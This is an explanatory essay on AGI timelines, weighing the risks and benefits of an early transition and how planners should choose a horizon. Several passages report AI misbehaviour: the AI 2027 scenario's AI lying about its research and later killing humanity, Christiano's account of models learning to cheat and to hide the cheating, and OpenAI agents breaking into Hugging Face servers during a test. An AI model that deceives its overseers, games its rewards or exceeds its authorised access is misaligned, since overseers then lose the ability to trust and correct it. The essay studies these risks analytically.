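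Investors may also be wrong about when AGI will arrive. Most have no special knowledge of AI, and those who expect transformative AI have little reason to bet on it. Betting on higher interest rates pays off only if other investors come to agree while money still matters, and that could take years. And if most of the gains went to a few owners of AI companies, ordinary savers might expect to become poorer and save more, which would keep rates low even if AGI were close.

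Finally, the calculation depends on AI changing people's wealth or survival, and AGI could exist for years before it does either. Low rates are therefore compatible with AGI in 2030 followed by two decades of slow adoption, which is what one would expect from Narayanan and Kapoor's argument.

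## Would an early transition be utopian or catastrophic?

People who expect an early transition to go wonderfully and people who expect it to end in disaster both think AI could surpass the best human experts within a few years and would then change the world much faster than people could. They disagree about whether anyone will be able to direct the change.

Some people take both possibilities seriously. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote the best-known hopeful account, *Machines of Loving Grace*, in 2024. In it he says he concentrates on the risks because they are the only thing standing in the way of a very good future. In September 2026 he warned that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six to 12 months unless companies spent more time on safeguards, according to The Korea Times' *AI industry debate* (2026).

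### A century of medicine in ten years

Amodei's essay is about the five to ten years after "powerful AI" arrives. He means a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, can work alone for weeks, and runs as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. For each problem, he considers how much extra intelligence would help and what other factors would slow progress.

He lists five limits. Cells grow and machines run at their own speed. Data may be missing, as in particle physics, where even a superintelligence might have to wait for a larger accelerator. Some systems are too chaotic to predict. Laws and habits slow change, and the laws of physics make some things impossible. Intelligence can get around some of these limits in time, for example by inventing laboratory methods that replace animal experiments.

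Amodei thinks a shortage of intelligence is the main limit on progress in biology. He estimates that about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique, drives more than half of the field's progress. The same few researchers often make several of these discoveries, which suggests skill rather than luck, and many could have been made sooner. Biologists knew about CRISPR, a bacterial defence system, for some 25 years before anyone turned it into a gene-editing tool. He guesses that powerful AI would make such discoveries at least ten times as often, producing 50 to 100 years of progress in five to ten years. He doubts that a century of progress could happen in one year, because some experiments have to wait for the results of others.

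The estimate depends on his claim that the rest of biology mostly follows from the major discoveries. If those discoveries account for half of progress and the other half continues at its old pace, overall progress would be 5.5 times as fast. Fifty years of progress would then take nine years, and a century would take 18.

Amodei argues that clinical trials are a smaller obstacle than they seem, because they are slow mainly when a drug barely works. Regulators approved the COVID mRNA vaccines in nine months. He expects nearly all infectious diseases, most cancers and most mental illness to become preventable or curable, and perhaps the human lifespan to double to 150. A doubled lifespan would be hard to confirm by 2045 because ageing takes decades, so researchers would first need reliable early signs that a treatment was slowing it.

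If powerful AI arrived in 2028, most of these advances would come between 2033 and 2038. But Amodei assumes that the AI obeys laws and avoids harming people, and says that without this assumption the discussion returns to the risks. The limits he describes would also slow beneficial uses more than harmful ones. A new medicine has to pass trials and win patients' trust, but an AI trying to spread a disease or break into computers would not have to do either. The worst harms of an early transition could therefore come years before its greatest benefits.

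### The decision in *AI 2027*

The *AI 2027* scenario has two endings that depend on one decision. Late in 2027, researchers at the fictional company OpenBrain discover that their AI has been lying about research that could reveal its true goals. The news leaks and causes an outcry. Company leaders and defence officials must choose between continuing at full speed and going back to a less capable model. The evidence is alarming but inconclusive, a Chinese project is only months behind, and the people deciding would lose power by slowing down.

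In the race ending, they continue. The AI performs so well that the government uses it throughout the military and the civil service, and the AI cites competition with China to persuade the government to use it even more widely. It helps build an army of robots. Around 2030, once it no longer needs people, it kills them all with a biological weapon.

In the slowdown ending, the United States merges its leading AI projects and brings in outside researchers. The merged project switches to a design whose written reasoning people can read, which lets researchers catch hostile goals as they form. The resulting superintelligence obeys a small committee of company leaders and officials, makes a deal with its Chinese counterpart and brings rapid growth and prosperity.

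The second ending is good only because the committee mostly uses its power well. Kokotajlo and colleagues warn that any group in sole control of a superintelligence could seize power permanently, because the group would no longer need the support of the public or even of its allies. Learning to control AI therefore doesn't settle who should control it. Kokotajlo and colleagues present both endings as forecasts of what might happen and recommend neither.

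### The argument that any superintelligence would be fatal

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute think that a brief slowdown like the one in *AI 2027* would not be enough. Their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* starts from the fact that developers do not write an AI's goals into it. Training adjusts billions of numbers until the system performs well, and many different goals could produce the same performance.

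Yudkowsky and Soares compare AI training to human evolution. Natural selection gave people a taste for sugar because it supplied energy, and people then invented sweeteners that supply almost none. They expect a superintelligence to depart from its training in a similar way once it has new options. They argue that most of the goals it might have would be easier to achieve with the land, energy and materials that people need to live. Engineers usually learn from failures, but they couldn't learn from this one because nobody would survive it.

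Yudkowsky and Soares do not say when superintelligence will arrive. They expect present methods to produce the same result in 2028 as in 2045, so a later date would help only if researchers used the time to find better ones.

Whether their near-certainty is justified depends largely on how much tests of weaker systems reveal about stronger ones. If faults show up early and the repairs keep working as systems improve, careful developers could succeed. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that an AI too weak to overpower humanity operates under different conditions from one that could, so the decisive test would be the first one on an AI with that ability. The sweetener analogy shows that training can produce unintended goals, but not that every such goal would be fatal. Developers can also inspect and retrain their systems, which is a much closer check on the result than natural selection provided.

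### The warnings of November 2026

After METR reported that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, Eli Lifland wrote that he strongly feared that within three to 12 months people "might no longer be in control of our future". "Might" does not give a probability. His group's forecast for 2027 also assumed no deliberate slowdown. "Loss of control" is itself ambiguous. Mowshowitz quotes an OpenAI employee who complained that some people use it to mean human extinction, while others mean something milder, such as a gradual loss of influence.

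Paul Christiano, who sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board but was speaking for himself, gave three lectures that month. He defined a takeover as a situation in which AI systems pursue their own goals and decide what happens on Earth, and anyone who tried to stop them would be as powerless as a private citizen fighting the US military. He thinks many people would probably die in a takeover, but his definition does not require it.

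Christiano has given several estimates for different events and conditions. Inc. Russia (2026) reports the September figures in the table. The next two rows come from his lectures, published as *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano, 2026). The last row is Dwarkesh Patel's summary of their interview, as quoted by Mowshowitz in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026).

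| Date | Event | Chance | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| September | Catastrophic loss of control | 4% within a year, 15% within three years | None reported |
| November | AI takeover | "High" within three years, "meaningful" within 6–12 months | Realistic policy responses |
| November | AI takeover | About 50% | Developers build AI as quickly and easily as they can |
| November | Superintelligence able to overthrow a government | About one in three within a year | No slowdown |

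Christiano's 50% figure applies only to the most reckless path, so it does not mean that his estimate more than tripled in two months. The one-in-three figure is the chance that a dangerous system will exist, not that it will take over. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that in September he saw "meaningful risk" of losing control in the very near term. His figure for one year that month was 4%, so "meaningful" can refer to a fairly small probability. He says that no model or past record can supply these probabilities, so they are his personal opinion.

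Christiano's reasons come partly from how present systems behave. Developers train AI to earn high scores, and it sometimes learns to cheat or lie to get them. Punishing the cheating can teach it to cheat less visibly. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI agents taking a security test broke into the servers of another AI company, Hugging Face. Christiano thinks the attack followed nearly the same course as an attempted takeover would. The main differences were that the agents did not treat people as obstacles and were not aiming to seize control permanently.

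These differences matter a great deal, because cheating on a test is very different from wanting to rule the world. The International AI Safety Report of 2026, published before the attack, found early signs of the abilities AI would need for a loss of control, but not enough to cause one. Antena 3's *Avertismentul unui membru din conducerea OpenAI* cites Gary Marcus, who expects AI to worsen cyberattacks, biological weapons and disinformation but sees no credible way for it to cause human extinction soon. The acceleration behind the warnings may also differ between companies. Mother Jones reports that an OpenAI study published in November, with more data than METR's public report, found that progress in OpenAI's own models had sped up only slightly.

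### Does speed itself make a bad outcome likelier?

80,000 Hours points out that faster progress leaves less time to check each model before it helps build the next. At twice the old pace, Anthropic's models would have improved as much during METR's eleven weeks at the company as they once did in five months.

A shorter timeline need not matter if AI speeds up safety research as much as progress towards AGI. Suppose that, without AI's help, building AGI and working out how to make it safe would each take ten years. If AI doubles the speed of both, each takes five years. If it doubles the speed of progress towards AGI but makes safety research only 1.3 times as fast, AGI still arrives in five years, when the safety work is 65% complete. Such an imbalance is plausible because AI has improved most on tasks that a computer can grade, and it is hard to check whether a system has hidden goals.

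AI would do less to speed up courts, elections and negotiations between governments. In *AI 2027*, the public learns what the best systems can do months late, and that delay matters more once AI is doing the research. A lead of a few months also becomes a large gap in ability, which gives the leader more power to abuse and its rivals more reason to steal its work or attack. Lifland and colleagues expect China could probably steal the method for training a superhuman AI researcher, and perhaps the model itself.

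Delaying the transition would also delay its medical benefits. About 60 million people die each year. If the medical advances that Amodei describes could prevent half of those deaths, a one-year delay would lead to 30 million more deaths, or nearly 0.4% of the world's population. A delay would therefore save lives overall only if it reduced the risk of human extinction. Counting only people alive today, a one-year delay would have to reduce that risk by more than about 0.4 percentage points, and a ten-year delay by about four points. These thresholds are low compared with the risks that Christiano describes, and they would be lower still if narrower AI could provide some of the cures in the meantime.

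Deliberately delaying AGI could even increase the risk. If the price-performance of AI chips kept doubling every 1.7 years, computing power would be about 450 times cheaper after 15 years. A training run that costs $1 billion today would then cost about $2 million, before counting better algorithms. A government enforcing a slowdown would have to watch thousands of groups instead of a handful, and if one of them broke the agreement, progress could be very sudden. This problem comes from holding back a technology that people already know how to build. If AGI arrived late because it was difficult to invent, there would be less unused computing power available when it arrived.

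A slowdown can also come at the wrong moment. Christiano fears that if a company built a very powerful system and then delayed using it, someone would steal or leak the system or the techniques behind it. He therefore wants companies to slow down now, while they improve their security, so that they can safely stop later. According to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026), he also sees risks for anyone who chooses not to use powerful AI while others do.

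On balance, a fast transition is probably more likely to go badly, because safety research and institutions are the least likely to keep up. That is a reason to use any extra time well, but a later date does not guarantee that anyone will.

### What researchers expect

Many AI researchers take both extremes seriously. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes from high-level machine intelligence were more likely than bad ones. Yet 48% of these optimists, or about a third of all respondents, gave at least a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. Among those who thought bad outcomes more likely, 59% gave at least a 5% chance of an extremely good one.

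Portfolio reports that in the December 2024 survey, the median researcher gave a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, up from 5% in 2023. The mean was 18.3%. Across three versions of the question combined, 51% of researchers gave at least a 10% chance and 26% gave at least 25%.

Worried researchers may have been more likely to answer the survey. In a discussion of the previous survey, *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, Christiano considered the effect if people concerned about the risk were three times as likely to answer. Applied to the 2024 results, that assumption would still leave about 26% of researchers, down from 51%, giving a risk of at least 10%.

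None of these figures shows whether an early transition is more dangerous, because respondents were not asked to estimate the risk separately for HLMI arriving in 2030 and in 2045. Between 2022 and 2023, the expected date moved 13 years earlier while the median risk stayed at 5%. The date then moved only five years earlier between 2023 and 2024, but the median risk doubled.

Researchers' opinions about how fast AI should progress are not clear evidence either. Those in the 2023 survey disagreed about whether faster or slower progress would be better for humanity. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a newer survey in which more than half favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. The two surveys used different questions, so comparing them does not show whether researchers changed their minds.

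### Outcomes in between

People could also lose influence without any system seizing it. In the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026), David Krueger, who runs a non-profit concerned with AI's risks to society, says that people hand over more power to AI as it automates more of the economy. Each step can make sense to whoever takes it. A company that waits for a manager to approve every decision may lose customers to one that lets AI decide, and an army may fear that its enemy's machines will react faster than its officers. People could end up unable to take back control of these decisions without great loss, even if nobody chose that outcome.

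The Oxford researcher Fazl Barez regards this gradual loss as the real problem. In tportal's *AI bi mogao biti 'posljednja tehnologija koju će čovječanstvo izgraditi'*, he gives the example of a system that writes an email on request today but might tomorrow decide what to send according to its own values. A transition lasting until 2045 would give people more chances to notice such a change, but also more time to become dependent on AI. Slow progress therefore protects people less against this gradual loss than against a sudden takeover.

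The benefits could also be uneven. Amodei's forecast for medicine concerns what science could achieve, and he says that poverty and inequality will help determine whether infectious diseases disappear everywhere or only in some countries. A cure could exist in 2035 and still not reach most of the people who need it by 2045. If AI reliably did what a small group wanted, the economy could grow enormously while most people had no say in how it was run.

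Malcolm Murray, one of the writers of the International AI Safety Report, expects society to change slowly, as Narayanan and Kapoor do. He cites the "enormous inertia" of the real world in Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*. That inertia would limit both the benefits Amodei hopes for and the harms that require wide deployment, but it would not limit an attack by a system that could act without anyone's permission.

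### What a hopeful 2045 leaves out

The Future of Life Institute's contest required entrants to assume that humanity had survived AGI and kept control of it, so they could not describe a world in which people failed. In the race ending of *AI 2027*, by contrast, everyone is dead about 15 years before 2045. In the slowdown ending, a committee gains control of the future before most of the public knows what the technology can do.

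The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A* is also hopeful, but it focuses on the decisions that would have to come first. As Rodriguez and Cox describe it, the United States and China agree to ban runaway intelligence explosions and verify each other's compliance. Superintelligence then arrives in 2040, after a cautious decade in which researchers learn to control AI and governments spread its power widely. By 2045, superintelligence would have existed for five years, the minimum the contest set for AGI.

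The agreement would have to come long before that, and by the group's forecasts there may be only a year or two left to make it. Kokotajlo also wants AI companies to publish everything except the models themselves, so that outsiders can check their work. Axios' *First look* (2026) lists obstacles including a deadlocked Congress, tension with China and an American government that has only recently begun to take AI safety seriously. Kokotajlo thinks the plan is worth recommending even if its audience probably won't listen.

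A vision of 2045 can help people agree on what they want from AI, such as cures available to everyone and a say in how it is used. It is much less useful to an official in 2027 who has to decide whether a company should stop using its best model, when the evidence is incomplete and a rival is close to catching up.

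## How should a planner choose a horizon?

People have to make plans that depend on AI without knowing whether it will transform the world next year or after 2045. In *Broad Timelines*, Toby Ord argues that they should plan for a wide range of years rather than try to pick the right one. In March 2026, he published a median of 2038 for transformative AI, with an 80% interval from three to 100 years away. He gave the same median in July, in an interview with Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, but that was four months before METR's report on Anthropic led several other forecasters to move their dates.

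### Why the range should be wide

Ord's main reason is that well-informed people still disagree after years of argument. Someone who gives a narrow range of years has to believe that equally well-informed people with other dates are almost certainly wrong. But when two such people disagree, each is closer to the truth about half the time.

Individual forecasters are also unsure. Kokotajlo's distribution from early 2026 covered more than two decades, and a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum noted that Lifland's 80% interval for superintelligence ran from 2028 to 2165.

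This argument counts against a narrow range, but a reader could accept it and still have a median of 2030. Disagreement is also a weaker reason for doubt when one side has seen evidence that the other has not, as METR's investigators had in the autumn of 2026. Another commenter gave the full automation of AI research a 25% chance within two and a half years and a 50% chance within five. The commenter wrote that deferring to other experts changed this forecast little, because it moved the median later but also made very early dates more likely.

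Ord warns against using uncertainty as a reason to choose whichever credible year is most convenient. He compares this to a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't, because the experts also find no eruption credible. He also warns against waiting until AI experts agree, since they probably won't until transformative AI is arriving, and by then only hasty and blunt responses will be possible.

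### What a project is worth if it may come too late

Ord's reasoning can be turned into a simple calculation:

expected value = value if in time × chance that transformation has not come first × weight

The weight given to a case represents how much difference work aimed at that case would make. Ord treats transformation as a deadline because it would probably disrupt any plan that had not yet produced results.

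Ord gives the example of writing a book. He allows five years to plan it, find a publisher, write it and wait for it to influence people. He puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five, so the book keeps 80% of the value it would have if he were sure of being in time. He used to think it was too late to write another book, but now thinks he gave that argument too much weight.

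The table compares three projects, with the weight left at 1 for now. If it is ready in time, a rule change that takes effect in one year is worth 10, a book or new research field that takes five years is worth 20, and an institution that matures in 2045 is worth 35. These values are invented. Each cell gives the chance that the project is ready in time, followed by its expected value.

| Project | Median 2027 | Median 2038 (Ord) | Median 2050 |
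|---|---|---|---|
| Rule change, one year | 50%, 5 | 99%, 9.9 | 100%, 10 |
| Book or field, five years | 20%, 4 | 80%, 16 | 95%, 19 |
| Institution, 2045 | 10%, 3.5 | 40%, 14 | 60%, 21 |

The 50% in the first column is the midpoint of the 35–65% chance that Lifland and colleagues gave in November for TED-AI before 2028. The two figures below it are guesses. In the second column, the figures for one year and for 2045 are interpolated between points Ord published. The third column roughly follows the LEAP experts' forecast, assuming AGI comes this century. The three forecasts concern different milestones, so the columns show only how the choice of horizon depends on the date.

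The rule change is the best project if the median is 2027, the book is best on Ord's distribution, and the institution is best if the median is 2050. Different invented values would change these results, but a planner can still use the percentages to work out how much more a slow project must be worth. To match the rule change, the institution must be worth five times as much if the median is 2027, 2.5 times as much on Ord's distribution, and 1.7 times as much if the median is 2050.

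Ord guesses that when somebody's best option takes five to ten years to pay off, it remains the best about half of the time after allowing for the chance that transformative AI arrives first. On his distribution, a ten-year project keeps a little under 60% of its value, so it has to be about 1.7 times as good as the best quick alternative. He thinks gaps of that size are common, and mentions Giving What We Can, a charity he co-founded in 2009 that now has more than 10,000 members, and AI governance, which hardly existed as a field ten years ago and now employs hundreds of people. But he chose these examples knowing that they had succeeded. Most books and new organisations have far less influence, and any estimate of "value if in time" has to allow for that.

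The calculation also treats a project as worthless if transformation comes first, which can be badly wrong. With a median of 2027, the institution would have a higher expected value than the rule change if it kept just 5% of its value after an earlier transformation. The rule change may also become obsolete. If it did so by the end of 2031, it would help only if transformation came between 2028 and 2031. With the same median, its expected value would fall from 5 to 3, less than the book's.

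Someone who can do both projects one after the other only has to decide the order. Under Ord's distribution, delaying the book by a year lowers its chance of being in time from 80% to about 74%. Doing the rule change first is worth 24.7 in total, and doing the book first is worth 23.4. It is therefore slightly better here to start with the rule change, which is quicker, even though the book is worth more.

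### Should early arrival count for more?

Some people give early arrival more weight than its probability alone would justify. If transformation comes soon, few people will have worked on making it go well, so each person's contribution matters more. An early transition is also easier to prepare for because people can guess which companies, governments and techniques will be involved. The commenter who gave a 50% chance within five years adds that an early transition is riskier, and that preparing for one usually remains useful if AI takes longer, while work aimed at a late transition is less useful if AI comes early.

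An example from the blog Multiplier shows how much the weight can matter. Someone can start a two-year master's degree in public policy in January 2027 or go straight into an entry-level job. The degree makes each later year of work 40% more useful, until 2036. If transformative AI were certain to arrive at the end of 2033, the two choices would be equally useful, because five years of work with the degree are worth as much as seven without it. With a distribution of arrival dates instead of a single date, the degree is slightly better.

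The blogger then argues that the dates that matter are those of the most important decisions about AI, some of which will come after transformation. Following estimates by Ryan Greenblatt, the blogger assigns 15% of the decisions' importance to the years before 2029, 25% to 2029–32, 20% to 2033–36 and 40% to later years. Counting only the years in which the degree makes a difference, the job scores 15 + 25 + 20, or 60, and the degree scores 1.4 × (25 + 20), or 63. But if work before 2029 matters three times as much, the job's score rises to 90 while the degree's stays at 63.

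The threefold weight comes from a 2024 survey that asked a slightly different question, and the blogger admits it could be completely wrong. But any weight above 1.2 makes the job the better choice, so the example mainly shows that the original decision was very close.

The next table applies similar weights to the three projects. Work gets a weight of 3 if transformation comes by the end of 2031, 1 if it comes in 2032–45, and 1/3 if it comes later.

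| Project | Median 2027 | Median 2038 (Ord) | Median 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule change, one year | 10.3 | 11.0 | 7.0 |
| Book or field, five years | 2.7 | 10.7 | 11.0 |
| Institution, 2045 | 1.2 | 4.7 | 7.0 |

On Ord's distribution, the rule change now ties with the book. With a median of 2050, the institution falls from first place to a tie for last. These weights change the ranking about as much as moving the median by a decade or more, so people who agree about the date can still disagree about what to do.

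In Forethought's rough research note *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), Mia Taylor and Will MacAskill argue that people overlook advantages of later arrival, which leaves more time to train researchers, raise money and understand the problem. They report that the effective altruism community, which funds much of this work, has grown by 10–25% a year. At that rate, it would be two to six times as large in 2035 as in 2027, although movements can also shrink or change their aims.

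Taylor and MacAskill also ask how good the future would be if AI did not take over, since preventing a takeover is worth more if what follows is good. Each of them considered full automation of AI research in 2027, 2035 and 2045, and for each date multiplied four probabilities, such as the chance of avoiding a world in which fewer than 20 people control nearly everything. Both found the future most promising if automation came in 2035. For work aimed at 2027 to be as valuable as work aimed at 2035, it would have to reduce the risk of takeover by 29% more on Taylor's figures, or 54% more on MacAskill's.

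These percentages are very uncertain. The low score for 2045 depends heavily on the assumptions that China is more likely to lead by then and that a Chinese lead would more often end in extreme concentration of power. Taylor's four figures for 2045 multiply to 0.16, not the 0.14 in the note. She and MacAskill say that repeating the exercise on another day could easily give a different ranking.

Their advice depends on the planner's work. People who can start reducing takeover risk immediately should concentrate on scenarios in which AGI arrives early, while funders should focus on dates nearer 2035, because it takes years to spend large sums well. For work on making the world after AGI fairer or wiser, they tentatively suggest dates such as 2045. Planners whose work does not affect how the transition goes, such as a water authority, have little reason to use these weights.

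Ord recommends that governments, universities and civil society give early arrival somewhat more weight than its probability alone would justify, but suspects that AI safety specialists already do so and may be overdoing it. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum disagrees about the specialists. The commenter thinks they spend too much effort on aligning AI and too little on gaining time, and that hardly anyone who studies AI's other problems asks how to solve them if AGI comes soon.

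### Preparing without an agreed date

Sarma and colleagues recommend using forecasts to decide which scenarios to prepare for, without treating any date as a target. They compare early AGI with a war over Taiwan, which defence planners prepare for without first agreeing how likely it is.

Preparing too early and preparing too late can both do harm, but people often say that preparing too late does more. If transformative AI came in the early 2030s and governments were not ready, companies might deploy dangerous systems without safeguards. If it came in 2050, governments that had started in the 2020s would have paid early for technical staff, testing and monitoring that are useful anyway. Sarma and colleagues point out that the harm from overpreparing is harder to see. Premature rules can favour large companies over new ones, hold back defensive uses of AI and discourage research, and nobody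 can count the inventions they prevent. The argument that late preparation does more harm can also justify almost any amount of precaution, since there is always some chance of a catastrophe.

Their answer is to start with measures that help whenever AGI arrives, such as the ability to test AI systems and forums where governments can coordinate. They time other policies according to what each has to respond to:

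- **Security** measures should respond to demonstrated abilities and assume the earlier of the plausible dates.
- **Research, training and computing infrastructure** need steady support whatever the forecasts, because stopping and restarting is expensive.
- **Help for workers** can wait for visible effects on jobs and wages, but governments have to prepare the programmes in advance.

The last point allows less delay than it seems to, because legislation to expand unemployment insurance and retraining can take years. Sarma and colleagues warn that if AI replaced many kinds of office work at once, workers might have no comparable jobs to retrain for.

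They also want planners to name observable events that would make them reconsider their horizon, such as AI completing software projects of several weeks on its own or automating more than half of AI research. Both could be close. METR measured a 16-hour task horizon in March 2026, and reaching two working weeks would take 2.3 more doublings, or about nine months at the recent rate. Reaching that length at an 80% success rate would take about 17 months. Anthropic's estimate of the share of its AI research that Claude leads rose by about 25 percentage points between February and August, and another such rise would bring it to about half in February 2027. However, Claude leads this work under supervision, which is less than full automation.

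Sarma and colleagues advise against using such events as automatic triggers. AI has already passed professional examinations and other tests that once seemed important, and no single result changed policy much. It can also be unclear whether a threshold has been reached, as with the one in Anthropic's safety policy. Planners can avoid some of these problems by agreeing in advance who will measure the result and by committing only to review the plan, not to take a particular action.

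A forecast is also more useful if it shows how a decision would change the outcome. An official who hears that AGI has a 20% chance of arriving by 2030 still does not know whether a new law would make that more or less likely. Sarma and colleagues therefore recommend asking forecasters how their dates would change under different policies.

### Surviving both an early and a late arrival

Mowshowitz proposes a test for near-term plans. A plan is bad if it assumes that nothing decisive will happen in 2027, or if it depends on decisive events happening that year and has no fallback. He considers both outcomes realistic.

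A charity fails the test if it spends its whole budget in 2027, assuming that money will soon be useless, because it would have nothing left for 2028. A ministry also fails if it won't have its first AI specialists until 2032. A research institute could pass by publishing useful work every year while training people for the 2030s. Mowshowitz has seen no plan that would make superintelligence likely to go well if somebody built it in 2027, and he thinks the priority for that case is to gain more time.

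The test does not show how to divide money between the two cases. Suppose a foundation has $100 million, transformation has a 40% chance of coming early, and each grant helps in only one of the two cases. If the benefit grows with the square root of spending, because the foundation funds the best opportunities first, the expected benefit is 4 if all the money goes to the early case and 6 if it all goes to the late case. The best split, $31 million for the early case and $69 million for the late one, raises it to 7.2. If success in the early case matters three times as much, the best split becomes $80 million for the early case and $20 million for the late one.

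An individual can't divide a career so easily. Ord suggested to Wiblin that different people specialise in different horizons, so that the community covers the range instead of everyone making the same bet. The best location for a project can also depend on when transformation arrives. Ord sees no point in starting a European competitor to the American AI companies if transformation is two years away, but thinks it could be the most important project of all if it is ten years away.

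### What 2045 is good for

A horizon of 2045 suits things that take decades to build or wear out, especially if they would still be useful after a transformation. People will need water in 2045 whether or not AI does most of the work, so pipes keep much of their value. A plan for office buildings or for the number of accountants to train depends far more on AI, so some flexibility is worth paying for. Suppose building everything now costs $100 million, while building in two stages costs $60 million per stage. Staging is cheaper on average if the chance that nobody will need the second half is more than one in three.

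Considering a distant year can also remind planners how much else may change. Ord notes that even by 2035 the leading AI companies may have failed, China may make better chips than its rivals, and mass unemployment may have transformed public opinion about AI. In their 2045 scenario, Taylor and MacAskill consider China and the United States equally likely to lead. Training students, supporting politicians who still hold junior offices, and building up AI safety research in China all look more worthwhile with a 2045 horizon than with a 2027 one.

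The year 2045 is misleading as a deadline. Under the three distributions in the first table, the chance that transformation comes by the end of 2045 is 90%, 60% and 40%. Even with a median of 2050, someone who assumes there is time until 2045 has a 40% chance of being wrong. On Ord's figures, someone who will accept only a 10% chance of being late would have to finish by about 2029.

Choosing 2045 as a compromise between early and late forecasts is risky. If a planner thinks transformative AI is equally likely to arrive around 2030 or around 2060, preparations completed in 2045 would be 15 years late in the first case. In the second, they might be designed for companies, laws and technologies that no longer exist. The planner would do better to have some preparations ready by 2030 and keep the means to adapt them later.

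Goals for 2045, such as giving everyone access to new medicines, also need earlier deadlines. If a government wants an agency to oversee advanced AI in 2045, it can decide now what the agency should eventually be able to do. But the agency needs some staff and legal powers by 2027. Its plan also needs a review whenever the evidence about AI changes substantially, as it did several times in 2026.
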